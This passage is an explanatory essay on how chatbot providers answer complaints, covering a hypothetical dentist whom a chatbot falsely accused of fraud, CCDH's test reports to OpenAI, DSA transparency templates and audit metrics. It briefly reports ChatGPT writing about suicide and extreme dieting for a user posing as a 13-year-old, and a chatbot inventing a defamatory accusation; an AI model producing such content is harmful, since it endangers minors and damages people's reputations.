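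| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

For every 100 unwanted videos shown to a user whose click did nothing, a user whose click sent a "Dislike" still got about 88. One user rejected a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough every week, and similar medical horror stories kept appearing for three months.

YouTube objected that the method ignored how its controls work. The objection has some merit, since a person who blocks one channel hasn't clearly asked YouTube to hide similar videos from other channels. But many of the more than 2,700 people who answered Mozilla's survey felt that the buttons did nothing, so the buttons at least failed to do what those users wanted.

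The study is useful to a chatbot provider because it had a control group. Without one, Mozilla could have counted the unwanted videos but not worked out how many the buttons had prevented. A provider could test its thumbs-down the same way, by randomly leaving half of the ratings out of a trial training run and comparing the resulting model with one trained on all of them. It shouldn't do this with complaints, because people like the dentist would go without a remedy if they were in the control group.

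### What to tell the complainant

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the campaign group that criticised ChatGPT's reporting design, later tested whether people who report ChatGPT's answers get a response. It posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and got ChatGPT to write about suicide and extreme dieting. In September 2025 it reported the 20 most harmful answers through OpenAI's form for EU users. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* states that after two weeks the group had received one reply, which took seven days. The reply did not identify the report it was answering, give next steps, or offer any assurance that OpenAI would train the chatbot to avoid such answers.

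All 20 reports came from one account on one day. Even if OpenAI had handled each independently, the true reply rate could plausibly be as high as 25%. OpenAI may also have acted on some reports without telling the sender, though the girl in the test could not have known that.

Social media companies and other large services have similar trouble. The accounting firm KPMG compared the independent audits that the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires. In 2024/2025, 43% of the audit reports gave a negative opinion on the duty to tell people promptly what the service decided about their notice and how they can contest it, and no other duty had a higher share of negative opinions.

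A truthful reply to the dentist could be quite short:

> You told us in case 4172 that our chatbot accused you of losing your licence for fraud. The licensing register shows that you have a licence and have never lost it, so the accusation was false. We found no web page that makes the accusation, so the chatbot probably invented it. On 3 March we switched on a filter that blocks the accusation, and the chatbot now checks the register when someone asks about you. We then asked it about you 1,000 times, and the accusation did not appear. We have added a question based on your case, without your name, to our tests of new models. We have not used your complaint for training. We have not decided whether to retrain the model, and will write to you about this by 1 June. We can't promise that the accusation will never appear again, and we can't reach everyone who has read it. If you see it, you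 can reply to this message and we will reopen your case. If you think we have made a mistake, you have until 3 September to ask for a different reviewer to look at your case.

The last paragraph is cautious because, even after 1,000 clean answers, the accusation could still appear in about 3 in 1,000. If 100 patients a month ask about her, one of them might read it every three months or so.

"We will use your feedback to improve our models" would be a worse sentence than any of these, because she would learn nothing from it about her own case and the provider may not yet know whether it is true. OpenAI tells people who report content that its Model Quality team may review it and may apply filters. That wording is fine on a help page, but a provider replying to one person should say whether its team reviewed the report and whether it applied filters.

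If the provider rejects a complaint, the reply should also name the evidence that would change the provider's decision. If the provider has promised to tell the complainant about retraining, it has to send a second message even if no retraining takes place.

### What an outside auditor needs

The dentist can check one reply, but she can't tell whether the provider treats other people equally well. An auditor needs figures for all complaints, and EU law already requires some of them. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) contains the templates that online services must fill in for their reports under the DSA.

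In its vocabulary, the dentist's first message would be a "notice", and only her objection to the provider's decision would be a "complaint". "Decisions upheld" means the provider's original decision stood, so her complaint failed.

| Figure | What it would reveal | In the EU templates? |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decision | How long a false statement stays up | Partly |
| Share of complaints upheld | Whether complaining gets results | Partly, as the number of actions after notices |
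| Share reversed on appeal | Whether reviewers correct one another | Yes |
| Recurrence after a remedy | Whether corrections last | No |
| Share used in training | What the provider takes from complainants | No |

The reported time to decision is incomplete because a provider may leave out notices on which it decided not to act. A provider that acts on 100 notices within two hours and takes 60 days to reject another 900 can report a median of two hours or less. An auditor should ask for the median over all decisions and the time within which the provider decided 90% of cases.

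Because people who complain or appeal are not a random sample, the auditor should also have independent reviewers decide some closed cases again.

To see whether a problem recurs, the provider can keep asking the model the question that led to each upheld complaint. If the accusation still appears in 1% of answers about the dentist, asking 20 times a month would have only an 18% chance of catching it in a given month, but a 91% chance over a year.

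The share of complaints used in training is most informative when reported with the share answered. A provider that trained on 400 of 500 complaints and replied to 50 would have used at least 350 without replying to the people who sent them. A provider could publish this number without revealing anything about its models.

### What providers publish

OpenAI used the Commission's templates for its 2025 report, which covers notices, internal complaints and outside disputes. Its median times can be misleading because, for a broad category such as the protection of minors, OpenAI takes the median of the subcategories' medians, regardless of how many notices each subcategory received. If one subcategory had 1,000 notices with a median of 200 hours, another had ten with a median of two hours, and a third had five with a median of one hour, the reported figure would be two hours, although about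 half of all the notices took 200 hours or more.

OpenAI's appeals also seem to be mainly for people other than the complainant. OpenAI describes how users can appeal when it acts against their content or activity, and its report for 2024 says that a human reviews appeals from users whose accounts it has closed. Neither description mentions an appeal for someone whose report OpenAI rejected. The headline figures in OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* cover government requests and child safety, so a reader has to open the DSA reports to find anything about complaints.

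Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* gives more figures on appeals, but they too concern accounts. Between July and December 2025, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, about 3% of the appeals. These figures don't show how Anthropic handles a complaint that Claude defamed someone. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the features of Claude.ai that fall under the DSA, and Anthropic notes that the templates don't always suit a service like Claude.ai.

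More useful reporting is possible. In *Appeals by Reporters*, Automattic, which runs the blogging site Tumblr, has a separate category for people who reported someone else's content. The dentist is in the same position, and a chatbot provider could easily copy the distinction.

Figures published in a standard format can also be wrong. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined the first reports that the eight largest social media platforms in the EU filed on the new templates. All eight had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, 1.65 times the country's residents, active businesses and monthly foreign tourists combined.

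An auditor therefore needs the case records behind the totals. Once ChatGPT's designation lets approved researchers request data from OpenAI, as Vermeulen and Lemoine describe, a researcher could ask for a random sample of complaints, with names removed, and check how many people got an answer, how long they waited, and whether ChatGPT still does what they complained about.
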